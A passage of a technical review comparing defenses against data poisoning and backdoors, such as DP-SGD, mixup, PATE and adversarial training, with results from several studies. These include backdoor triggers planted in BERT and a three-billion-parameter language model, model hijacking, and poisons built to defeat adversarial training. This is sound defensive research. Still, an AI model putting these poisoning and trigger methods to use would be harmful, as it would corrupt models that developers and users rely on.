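DP-SGD works on gradients, so it should help most if poisoned examples have unusual gradients. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, checked this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale photographs of clothing. They took 10,800 pictures of dresses and coats and added 100 poisons, each a dress with a coat faintly or strongly overlaid, labeled "dress". While training a linear classifier on the mixture, they compared the average gradients of poisoned and clean images. The poisoned gradients were larger and pointed against the clean ones. Both differences were more consistent when the overlay was stronger. The difference in size was even greater when they retrained a network already trained on the clean images, because those images then produced small gradients.

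Hong and colleagues got a different result with backdoors. They put a white square in the corner of some images, labeled them "coat" and added them to the training set at a rate of 1%. The gradients from these images differed from clean gradients at first, but the difference faded during retraining. Once a network has learned the trigger, the poisoned images no longer cause errors, so their gradients shrink. Clipping therefore has to limit a backdoor's effect early in training, before the network learns the trigger.

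### One poison and many poisons

Hong and colleagues then tested DP-SGD against targeted poisoning by feature collision. They trained a model on clean data and retrained it for 50 epochs (passes over the data) with poison added. The attacker knew the model's parameters and could prepare up to 100 candidate poisons for each target. The attack counted as a success if any candidate, used alone, made the model misclassify the target at any point during retraining.

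Without a defense, a single poisoned example succeeded against 46.6% of the targets on Purchase-100 (10,000 shopping records, logistic regression) and 50% on CIFAR-10 (a convolutional network). Clipping alone, with a norm of C = 0.1, cut these rates to 9.3% and 21%. It reduced accuracy by less than 10% on Purchase-100 but by 48% on CIFAR-10. These reductions are relative, so a 48% reduction would lower an accuracy of 60% to about 31%. A CIFAR-10 run with added noise (σ = 0.4) had the same 21% success rate but reduced accuracy by only 15%, probably because the noise allowed a looser clipping norm. On Fashion-MNIST, clipping with C = 1 cut the success rate to 1.3% and reduced accuracy by 4%.

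Clipping was much less useful once the attacker could use several poisons together, because clipped gradients that point in the same direction still add up. On Purchase-100, the attack's success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping norm. Tighter clipping only raised the average number of poisons needed, from 1.1 at C = 8 to 5.4 at C = 0.1, and clipping below 0.1 brought no further benefit.

Noise did stop these attacks, but it reduced accuracy too much to be practical. With σ = 0.4, the success rate against logistic regression fell to 7.1% and the attacker needed 27.5 poisons on average, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. A small neural network with σ = 1 resisted every attack but lost 61% of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues point out that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, although gradients shrink as the model learns. They suggest scaling the noise to the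 gradients of the previous epoch, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

Some of the protection remained when a model trained with DP-SGD was later retrained on poisoned data with ordinary training. A single poison succeeded against 16.7% of targets, compared with 46.6% for a model that had never had private training. With several poisons the attack always succeeded, but it needed 3.5 of them on average instead of 1.8.

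The results for availability attacks were mixed. Hong and colleagues added up to 4,320 poisons to the 10,800 dresses and coats. Randomly flipped labels reduced an undefended linear model's accuracy by 2.8%, and clipping with C = 4 reduced the drop to 1.1%. Adding noise made the drop larger again. A stronger attack, by Steinhardt and colleagues, reduced the undefended model's accuracy by 17.8%, and no setting helped. With C = 2 the drop rose to 21.7%. This attack consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat and 350 copies of two dresses, and clipping limits the influence of each copy but not the number of copies.

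Hong and colleagues chose settings for their effect on the attacks and did not aim for a particular ε. Many of the settings that worked give no meaningful privacy guarantee.

### Backdoors in text and images

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, tested backdoors on three text datasets: film reviews from IMDb, short questions from TREC, and descriptions of Wikipedia entries from DBpedia. DBpedia has 560,000 training records, well above the 100,000 samples in Lukas and Kerschbaum's claim. The attacker added the phrase "differential privacy" to the start of some texts and changed their labels. When calculating attack success rates, Xu and colleagues subtracted the share of the same test inputs that the model got wrong without the trigger, so the rates can fall slightly below zero.

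The table shows their results for BERT, a pretrained language model with 109 million parameters. For clipping alone and noise alone, it gives the mildest setting that brought attack success below 20%. The last column gives the one combination of clipping and noise they report for each dataset. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success.

| Dataset | Training records | Poison count (k) | No defense | Clipping only | Noise only | Both |
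|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 25,000 | 100 | 88.2% / 90.7% | 84.8% / −0.9% (C = 10⁻⁵) | 86.4% / 4.3% (σ = 0.01) | 86.8% / 33.9% (C = 10⁻⁴, σ = 0.005) |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | 500 | 95.6% / 75.1% | 99.2% / −0.2% (C = 10⁻⁵) | 99.1% / 0.0% (σ = 0.01) | 99.2% / 44.5% (C = 10⁻³, σ = 0.005) |
| TREC | 5,452 | 25 | 95.8% / 100% | 62.0% / 16.0% (C = 10⁻⁷) | 40.4% / 0.0% (σ = 1) | 87.4% / 30.8% (C = 10⁻⁶, σ = 0.1) |

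On IMDb and DBpedia, either half of DP-SGD removed the backdoor at little cost in accuracy. On TREC, both halves ruined the model before they removed the backdoor. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because TREC's questions average only 11 words, so the trigger makes up a large part of the text. TREC is also where combining clipping and noise helped most. On the other two datasets the combinations beat either component at the same setting, but slightly tighter clipping alone did better still. (The undefended DBpedia model was probably just an unlucky training run, since even very loose clipping raised its accuracy to about 99%.)

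The defense went abruptly from failing to working. On DBpedia, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time with clipping at 10⁻⁴, but clipping at 10⁻⁵ eliminated it. The two models had clean accuracies of 99.3% and 99.2%, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use clean accuracy to tell them apart.

The clipping norm needed also depends on the attack. Xu and colleagues used a gradient-based search to find more effective three-word triggers and tested them on the two smaller models. For a convolutional network on DBpedia, clipping at 10⁻⁶ reduced the success rate of the "differential privacy" trigger to 0.1%, but the optimized trigger still succeeded 76.8% of the time. Stopping it required a clipping norm of 10⁻⁷, which lowered clean accuracy to 96.8%. Strong clipping also lengthened training from an average of about 9 epochs to about 29.

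Again, the settings that worked on IMDb and DBpedia offer no real privacy, because they used either no noise or so little (σ = 0.01) that a single record's clipped gradient can be 100 times the noise's standard deviation.

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) measured ε in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, they trained only the last layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Their main attack used many poisoned images. It put a small patch on half the images of one class and gave them the label of another, which poisoned about 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Without a defense, the CIFAR-10 model was 91.2% accurate on clean images, and the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time.

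More noise lowered both the backdoor's success rate and accuracy on ordinary images, and the trade-off between them depended on the optimizer. The clipping norm also mattered, but in no consistent direction. At one low learning rate, the backdoor persisted when the clipping norm was small and the noise was high. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the network could barely learn the ordinary images under these conditions but still learned the trigger, which looks the same every time. Badly tuned DP-SGD can therefore reduce accuracy on ordinary images without removing the backdoor.

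The number of poisoned images again made a large difference. At ε = 1, attacks that poisoned up to 10% of the class (about 500 CIFAR-10 images) failed completely, and accuracy fell by about 10%. Above that level, attacks succeeded more often as the number of poisoned images grew.

### Mixing images, splitting the data and hiding labels

*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) limits a record's influence in a different way from DP-SGD. It averages several training images into one, then adds noise to the result instead of to the gradients. The averaging, known as mixup, is a common way to improve image classifiers. An equal mix of three cat images and one dog image, for example, gets the label "75% cat, 25% dog". If one of the four images is poisoned, the mix contains it at a quarter of its strength, so the same amount of noise hides it better.

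They proved a privacy guarantee for this method. Let m be the number of images in each mix, n the number of original images, T the number of mixes and s the scale of the noise, in units where the two most different images are a distance of 1 apart. For large datasets,

ε = T · ln( 1 + (m/n) · (e^(1/(ms)) − 1) ) ≤ T/(ms)

The simple bound on the right falls m-fold when the defender mixes m images, and Borgnia and colleagues describe the gain as at least m-fold. The exact expression does not fall by a fixed factor, because each original image also appears in m times as many mixes. With 50,000 originals, 50,000 mixes and s = 0.1, mixing four images cuts ε from about 18,000 to 45. With s = 1, it cuts ε only from 1.7 to 1.1. Mixing therefore helps much less when the guarantee is already strong than when it is too weak to be useful. In any case, the experiments used far too little noise for a useful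 guarantee. The noise changed pixels by a few percent of their range, while the theorem measures the distance between images by summing over all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

Mixing worked better in practice than its guarantee would suggest. Borgnia and colleagues tested it without adding noise. When they put a small patch on 500 CIFAR-10 images of the target class, the backdoor succeeded 45.6% of the time against an ordinary network and 23.9% against one trained with mixup. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, reduced this to 7.0% and raised clean accuracy from 94.3% to 95.1%. When they patched all 5,000 images of the class, mixup no longer helped and the backdoor succeeded 99.8% of the time, but CutMix still held it to 14.1%.

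They also tested defenses against gradient matching, a targeted poisoning attack that slightly alters 500 images so that their gradients push the model toward misclassifying the target. Mixing four images reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, but an adaptive version that took the mixing into account succeeded 55% of the time. Another augmentation, MaxUp, generates several altered versions of each image and trains on the one on which the model does worst. It reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 20%, and adding noise to it stopped the attack entirely. On ImageNet, mixing four images without noise reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 30% over ten trials.

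Borgnia and colleagues report an attack success rate of 86% against DP-SGD in the same setting, but this is weak evidence of how well DP-SGD defends against poisoning. Their network used batch normalization, which makes the output for each example depend on the others in its batch, so they clipped the average gradient of each batch rather than each example's gradient. As the earlier film-review calculation showed, clipping after averaging can leave a poison's influence unchanged.

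Razmi and colleagues compared DP-SGD with PATE, a differentially private method similar to partition voting. In their version, 200 "teacher" models each learned from a separate part of the data and voted on labels for 10,000 other images. They added noise to the votes, then trained a "student" model on the winning labels. They also tried two methods that protect the privacy of only the labels. ALIBI adds noise to the labels and then estimates the true ones during training. LP-2ST trains in two stages and randomly replaces labels with classes that the first-stage model rates as likely.

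For each method, they looked for the loosest privacy budget at which a backdoor in 10% of the class succeeded at most 1% of the time on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy | ε | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 88.7% | 2 | 140 s |
| PATE | 85.0% | unlimited (no noise) | 220 s |
| ALIBI (labels only) | 89.5% | 2 | 59 s |
| LP-2ST (labels only) | 79.9% | 0.9 | 58 s |

DP-SGD and ALIBI came within about three points of the undefended model. Their privacy budgets aren't directly comparable, because ε for label-only methods such as ALIBI covers only a change of label. That guarantee doesn't cover clean-label attacks such as feature collision.

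PATE did best against the heavy attack when Razmi and colleagues turned its noise off. Discarding any image on which the teachers disagreed too much helped. Adding noise sharply reduced accuracy, and ε was still 4 even at a high noise level. Without noise, PATE lacks the usual kind of privacy guarantee, so its success comes from splitting the data and voting, as in Deep Partition Aggregation.

### Clipping or noise

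Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that differential privacy itself is no defense, and that DP-SGD's successes probably come from clipping. They also object to how others had used the theorem of Ma and colleagues. The theorem compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data, but a defender deciding whether to use private training needs to know how it compares with ordinary training.

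Oprea and Jagielski therefore defined a vulnerability score, using the model's loss on the attacker's target:

V = (private loss, poisoned data − ordinary loss, clean data) / (ordinary loss, poisoned data − ordinary loss, clean data)

V is 0 for a perfect defense and 1 when there is no defense. For example, if the loss on the target is 0.1 in an ordinary model, 0.2 after poisoning, and 0.5 in a private model trained on the poisoned data, then V = 4, and the loss is higher with the defense than without it.

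The attack added five copies of the target with the wrong label. The private learner was logistic regression with a random term in its training objective, and its training approaches ordinary training as ε grows. On the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, the median V was 9.2 at ε = 2, 16.5 at ε = 1 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5. On artificial data, it was 1.2, 2.0 and 4.3 at the same values of ε. More privacy made the targets more vulnerable on both datasets. Poisoning most damaged the inputs that private models most often misclassified without poisoning. The correlations between the damage and the private models' accuracy were −0.96 and −0.83.

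On MNIST, five poisons have little effect on an ordinary model trained on thousands of digits, so the denominator of V is small and any general loss of accuracy produces a large score. A V of 27 therefore doesn't mean that the attack succeeds 27 times as often. But if the noise makes the model misclassify the target, it doesn't matter to the user whether an attacker or the defense caused the mistake.

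Oprea and Jagielski then trained with clipping and no noise. Clipped training beat ordinary training in 45% of cases at C = 0.1, 60% at C = 0.2 and 50% at C = 0.4, and it lowered accuracy by between 0.4 and 2.7 points. That is better than their private learner, which always did worse than ordinary training at the quartiles they report, but it is hardly a reliable defense. The private learner didn't use clipping, so they never tested what noise adds to clipping, which is the relevant question for DP-SGD.

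Noise mattered more in other studies. Hong and colleagues needed noise to defend against several poisons at once, and Razmi and colleagues conclude that randomness lowers attack success. Oprea and Jagielski mention two studies from 2019 that don't fit their account. Sun and colleagues found that adding noise helped more than clipping alone in federated learning. Du, Jia and Song used much larger models and found that private training helped to detect backdoors. Oprea and Jagielski suggest that private training may affect neural networks differently from linear models.

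DP-SGD scales its noise to the clipping norm C, so ε does not depend on C, and researchers can vary C while holding ε fixed to test whether the privacy guarantee explains the protection. If it does, attack success should barely change. Razmi and colleagues ran a test of this kind with σ fixed at 5.6, and attack success changed with the clipping norm and with the optimizer. This is fairly strong evidence that ε alone doesn't explain the protection.

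An experiment could isolate the effect of the noise by holding C fixed and raising σ from zero, for several poison counts. It would have to compare models at equal clean accuracy, because enough noise destroys the backdoor along with everything else the model learns. The two models of Hong and colleagues that lost 61% and 75% of their accuracy show this problem. A useful control would be an ordinary model whose training stops early, at the same clean accuracy as the private one. If the ordinary model resists the backdoor equally well, DP-SGD helps mainly because it makes the model learn less.

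Xu and colleagues came closest to such a test by varying clipping and noise separately. On IMDb and DBpedia, either one alone could remove the backdoor from BERT with little loss of accuracy, at settings where ε is meaningless. Both sides of the dispute are therefore probably partly right, since either component can counter a small number of poisoned examples without being strong enough for formal privacy.

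### A language model with three billion parameters

The experiments so far have used models that are small by current standards. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for testing how defenses affect risks they were not designed for. One of its tests applies DP-SGD to a backdoored version of Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the model to classify the 67,349 film-review snippets in the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The attacker inserted the meaningless string "cf" at a random place in some snippets and gave them the target label.

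They tested each model on 872 other snippets and repeated each run five times. A model trained on clean data without a defense reached 95.8% accuracy.

| Poison count (k) | Poison rate | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, ε = 1 | Attack success, ε = 8 | Clean accuracy, ε = 1 | Clean accuracy, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% | 17.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 90.3% | 94.4% |
| 67 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 90.1% | 94.2% |
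| 673 | 1% | 99.95% | 50.2% | 54.7% | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| 3,367 | 5% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% | 88.1% | 93.8% |

With 67 poisons, the attack succeeded almost every time without DP-SGD and almost never with it. At ε = 8, this protection lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points. With ten times as many poisons, the attack worked about half the time despite DP-SGD, and with 3,367, DP-SGD gave no protection. The accuracy loss was also largest at 3,367 poisons, at 7.6 points for ε = 1 and 2.0 points for ε = 8. Testing only one of these poison counts could have given a misleading picture of how well DP-SGD works.

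Waheed and colleagues say that this pattern follows the theorem of Ma and colleagues, since the protection weakens as the number of poisons grows. The theorem does predict that direction, but it doesn't account for the protection at 67 poisons. With k = 67 poisoned records and ε = 1, the factor e^(−kε) is about 10⁻²⁹, so the theorem guarantees practically nothing. The experiment did show protection at 67 poisons, but only against one attack on one model, and no theorem rules out that a better-designed set of 67 would get through.

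Waheed and colleagues' next explanation is more plausible. Clipping and noise can suppress 67 poisoned snippets because they are only a few outliers, but a few thousand form a sizable group whose gradients all point in the same direction.

The results also bear on the dispute over clipping. Going from ε = 8 to ε = 1 requires more noise, which lowered accuracy by about four points but hardly changed the attack's success rate. With 673 poisons, the rates were 50.2% and 54.7%, each with an uncertainty of four to five points. This suggests that the extra noise contributed little, and that most of the protection came from clipping or from the modest noise already present at ε = 8. A run with clipping and no noise would have helped to decide between these two, but the experiment doesn't include one.

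Some of the low success rates may also be due to the model leaning away from the target class, which would make any attack toward that class look weak. At ε = 1 and 67 poisons, the model misclassified about 10% of ordinary snippets but put only 2% of the triggered ones in the target class. If the trigger has little effect on this model, then most of its ordinary errors must be on snippets from the target class, with roughly 18% of that class misclassified. The problem is much smaller at ε = 8, where the total error rate was below 6%.

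Waheed and colleagues ran the same attack against ONION, a filter that uses a language model to find and delete out-of-place words. ONION kept attack success between 6.8% and 8.3% at every poison count and lowered accuracy by about two points. It is a better defense than DP-SGD against the trigger "cf" once there are hundreds of poisons. But ONION finds triggers because they are out of place, so one that reads like normal English would be harder to find. DP-SGD doesn't depend on the trigger looking out of place.

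### Looser budgets and other kinds of poisoning

In the language-model test, a loose budget of ε = 8 restored most of the accuracy and still stopped the smaller attacks. *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no budget that both preserved most of the accuracy and stopped its attack, model hijacking, which trains a model to perform a hidden task in addition to its official one. The victim fine-tunes the model on a small synthetic dataset from the attacker, typically with 50 images per class, and each image carries information about both tasks.

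An image classifier was fine-tuned with DP-SGD at privacy budgets from ε = 0.5 to ε = 16. Under the strictest budgets, accuracy on both the official task and the hidden task fell roughly to chance. Both accuracies began to recover at ε = 4, and at ε = 8 they were close to their values without a defense. No tested budget blocked the hidden task while preserving accuracy on the official one.

The two results are compatible. In the language-model test, the training data contained 67 poisons and more than 67,000 clean snippets, so the model could learn the main task from records unrelated to the attack. In the hijacking test, the attacker made the whole dataset and the model learned both tasks from every record, so limiting each record's influence can't separate the two tasks. The dataset was also tiny, which makes private training difficult even without an attacker.

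DP-SGD also protects only if it covers the attacker's contribution. In federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send in model updates, *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) reports that at ε = 1 a backdoor succeeded almost every time if the attacker skipped the private training step, and much less often if the attacker followed it. Even when the attacker follows it, the noise may hide the statistical traces that other defenses use to recognize poisoned updates. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) shows that poisoning meant to extract other people's private data can succeed despite differentially private training.

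## Experiments with ordinary adversarial training

DP-SGD is weakest against an attacker who controls many training records, whereas adversarial training can work even if the attacker has altered every training image, as long as each alteration is small and the labels are correct. But adversarial training often fails when the attacker puts a conspicuous patch on a few images, and it can make such a backdoor stronger.

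### Small changes to every image

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied availability attacks that slightly alter training images and leave the labels correct. They proved that adversarial training puts a ceiling on the damage:

1. The attacker replaces a clean image x with a poisoned image x̂ that differs from it by at most r, and keeps the label y.
2. Distance is symmetric, so x also lies within r of x̂.
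3. Adversarial training on x̂ looks for the highest loss within radius r of x̂. The clean image x is one of the candidates, so its loss cannot exceed that maximum: Loss(θ, x, y) ≤ max over ‖u‖ ≤ r of Loss(θ, x̂ + u, y).
4. Averaging over all images, the loss on the clean data is at most the adversarial loss on the poisoned data.

The defender can compute and minimize the adversarial loss without the clean images. The theorem holds for any classifier and any measure of distance, and its bound does not depend on the number of poisoned images. The guarantee holds only if the defender's radius is at least as large as the attacker's. A radius larger than the attacker's makes the bound looser than necessary.

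Even with the right radius, the theorem's upper bound on clean error can be high. If a model is as accurate on altered versions of the poisoned images as the best CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues was on altered test images, the theorem guarantees only 46% accuracy on the clean ones. The true bound can also be higher than the measured one, because the inner loop may miss the worst alteration.

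The experiments went much better than this. Tao and colleagues poisoned all of CIFAR-10 in six ways with r = 8/255, so that each color value of a pixel could change by about 3% of its range. The table gives clean accuracy:

| Poison | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Changes computed by a specially trained network | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |
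| Each image altered to resemble another class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Each image altered to resemble its own class more strongly | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| One pattern per class, resembling another class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| One pattern per class, resembling the same class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

Adding the same faint random pattern to every image of a class takes six seconds of computation and reduces an ordinary network to guessing among ten classes, because the network learns to recognize the patterns instead of the objects. Adversarial training brought accuracy back to within 2.4 points of what it achieves on clean data. Accuracy was still below the 94.6% that ordinary training reaches on clean data, mostly because adversarial training itself lowers accuracy. Random noise helped little, so the search for the worst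 alteration is essential.

Tao and colleagues explain the recovery with a toy problem. Each example has one strong feature, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and many weak features, which average only +0.01 and −0.01. All features have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 30,000 weak features, the best classifier is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker can reverse the weak features' averages by shifting each feature by 0.02, and a classifier trained on the shifted data is right on only 15.9% of clean examples. Adversarial training with r = 0.02 produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature, because the inner loop can always reverse the weak ones. This classifier is right 84.1% of the time, whether or not the training data was poisoned.

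A defender rarely knows the attacker's radius. In another CIFAR-10 test, the attacker could move each image by a straight-line distance of 0.5, and the best radius for the defender was about 0.4 for two of the poisons, 0.25 for two others and 0.1 for the random patterns. All of these radii are smaller than the theorem requires, so the attacks were probably well short of the worst case it covers.

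### Whether the defense is worth its cost

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used a similar method and compared several defenses against it. They altered each picture of a dog, for example, until a network trained on clean data classified it as a cat, but kept the label "dog". A new network trained on such pictures learns to connect catlike details with the label "dog" and then misclassifies real cats. With r = 8/255, this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to about 7%.

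Adversarial training brought accuracy back to 83.0%. DP-SGD, which is poorly suited to an attack that leaves no clean records, reached 24.6% with C = 1 and very little noise (σ = 0.005). Mixup reached 15.9%. CutMix reached only 10.1%, although it did well against patch backdoors in Borgnia and colleagues' tests.

Fowl and colleagues correctly conclude that no defense effectively restored accuracy to that of a model trained on clean data, but the poison probably accounts for only a small part of the 11.5-point gap. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training on unpoisoned data lowered the same type of network's accuracy by 9.4 points.

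The defense is also hard to justify unless the attacker controls nearly all the data. When Fowl and colleagues poisoned 90% of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean, ordinary training still reached 85.3% accuracy, and with half the images clean it reached 92.2%. Adversarial training on the fully poisoned dataset reached 83.0%. Poisoning every image makes most sense for someone who publishes a whole collection and wants to make it useless to scrapers, as a social media company might do to protect its users' photographs. Researchers call images poisoned for this purpose unlearnable examples.

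The attack also worked on ImageNet, which has more than a million images. A perturbation radius of 4/255 was enough to cut accuracy there from 66.6% to 3.6%. The comparison of defenses used only CIFAR-10, and Fowl and colleagues warn that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

### Poisons built to defeat adversarial training

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that such poisons can harm an adversarially trained model even when the defender's radius is as large as the attacker's. After the results above, researchers had widely assumed that a radius at least that large would prevent almost all of the harm. With both radii at 8/255, the paper's poisons lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models by 13.3 points, which is seven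 times the drop from earlier methods and equal to the effect of discarding 83% of the training data.

Their attack gives images from different classes the same features. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes a variant in which the attacker alters each image so that its internal features move toward the center of the nearest other class. This is consistent with the theorem of Tao and colleagues, which guarantees only that the clean loss cannot exceed the adversarial loss on the poisoned data. If poisoned images of dogs and cats have the same features, the adversarial loss stays high, so the clean loss can be high too.

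Many other poisons of this kind are easier to counter. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) was an early attempt to make one, and several more followed. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), two well-known methods, REM and SEM, work only if the defender's radius is less than half the attacker's. The defender can therefore counter them by training with a larger radius, but *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) points out that this also lowers accuracy on clean data.

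Newer poisons can still reduce accuracy under adversarial training. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its poisoned images gave 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points less than training on the originals. The implied baseline of 96% appears to come from ordinary training, so the gap includes the accuracy normally lost to adversarial training as well as the effect of the poison.

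Attackers can also adapt targeted poisoning to adversarial training. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) designed correctly labeled poisons that control an adversarially trained model's prediction on one chosen input by changing only a small part of the training data. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) proposes training on simulated poisons as a stronger defense against targeted poisoning, with less loss of accuracy.

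### Stronger backdoors in robust models

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a backdoor easier to plant. They put a small sticker in the corner of 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and left the labels unchanged. The sticker measured 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 pixels on the thousand-class ImageNet. This attack is weak against ordinary training because the images are correctly labeled, so the network can learn to classify them with little reliance on the sticker.

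| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 98.8% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 79.3% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 55.5% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

The ImageNet result is especially worrying because the attack needed so few poisoned images. Each class makes up only about 0.1% of ImageNet, so the 5% poisoning rate must refer to the target class, or roughly 65 images out of more than a million. On CIFAR-10, with 1% poisoned instead of 5%, the attack still succeeded 88.9% of the time with adversarial training, compared with 15.2% without it. With the sticker shrunk to a single pixel, the success rates were 69.8% with adversarial training and 31.1% without it.

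Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each kind of network uses. An adversarially trained network avoids faint details that a small alteration can reverse and relies on features that survive such alterations. A sticker is one such feature, and it always appears with the same label. The toy problem of Tao and colleagues suggests that losing the weak features makes the sticker more useful, because the network has fewer other ways to recognize the class.

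The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of the paper favored a narrower claim than a general trade-off, namely that robust models rely on different features and therefore tend to pick up triggers consistent with the image's class. The experiments support this claim better because they test stickers on correctly labeled images.

The same tendency makes one method of repairing trained models more effective. Neural Cleanse reconstructs possible triggers from the model and then trains it to ignore them. When the trigger was a complex watermark on CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 39.3% of the time after Neural Cleanse repaired an ordinary network, but only 1.2% of the time after it repaired an adversarially trained one. The comparison is imperfect because Weng and colleagues changed the labels of the poisoned images only for the ordinary network.

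### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

With a perturbation radius of 8/255, the inner loop of adversarial training can change every pixel, but only slightly. A black-and-white checkerboard patch can change a few pixels by their whole range, so the inner loop can neither erase it from a poisoned image nor add it to a clean one. Adversarial training trains the model to give the same answer throughout the neighborhood of each image, but the versions of an image with and without the patch lie in separate neighborhoods. The model can therefore classify them differently and still have a low adversarial loss.

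Measuring the total change instead doesn't help much. A 3 × 3 patch covers 27 color values, and changing each by half its range moves the image a straight-line distance of about 2.6. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried radii up to about 2.0 in this measure.

They also trained with a different kind of perturbation, which moves pixels to slightly different positions instead of changing their values. It distorts a checkerboard easily. The table shows results for two triggers on CIFAR-10, a 3 × 3 checkerboard in 0.5% of the training images and a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into 5% of them:

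| Trigger | Training perturbation | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | Pixel values, r = 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | Pixel values, r = 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Checkerboard | Pixel positions | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended picture | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | Pixel values, r = 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

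Moving pixels failed against the blended picture, and the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Small shifts in position don't remove a faint picture spread over the whole image, but the picture changes each pixel's value only a little, so ordinary adversarial training can largely cancel it. In both cases, searching for the worst-case change again worked much better than making random changes. At about 84% clean accuracy, the checkerboard attack still succeeded 45% of the time when pixels were shifted randomly.

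Tao and colleagues give an extreme example of a well-chosen perturbation, using images made of a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph. Ordinary networks trained on these images learn the digit and ignore the photograph. In earlier work, adversarial training with limited changes to the whole image didn't fix this, and the networks did no better than chance once the digit carried no information. Tao and colleagues let the inner loop change the digit completely but not the photograph, and one network then reached 91% accuracy with random digits. They knew which half of the image was misleading, but a defender facing an unknown trigger would not have that information.

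Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two perturbations, changing pixel positions and values in the same training step. Across seven versions of four attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered average attack success from 97.2% to 2.4% and average clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. DP-SGD did worse on both measures, with 75.5% attack success and 70.7% clean accuracy. Its result fits the earlier experiments, since the attacks used 500 to 2,500 poisoned images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the combination held average attack success to 5.5% but lowered accuracy by almost 20 points, and one blended trigger still succeeded 22.9% of the time.

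An adaptive attack, which optimized the poisons against an adversarially trained network, succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is weak evidence of security because the poisons may have been poorly optimized. The same attack succeeded only 48.7% of the time against an undefended network, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the optimization problem was too hard to solve well.

In a journal version of the paper, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) added more triggers and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They found the same pattern, but the combined defense no longer removed the checkerboard backdoor completely when they poisoned 5% or 10% of the data. Mixup and CutMix weakened checkerboard triggers on correctly labeled images but did poorly when the attacker also changed the labels. Borgnia and colleagues got their good CutMix results with patches on images of the target class, so those results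 may not carry over to attacks that change labels.

### Where the two backdoor studies disagree

Differences in the type and size of the perturbation explain most of the apparent conflict between Weng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues. Both found that changing pixel values by up to 8/255 strengthens a patch backdoor, and Gao and colleagues found the same up to 12/255. Gao and colleagues had their best results against patches when they changed pixel positions, which Weng and colleagues did not test.

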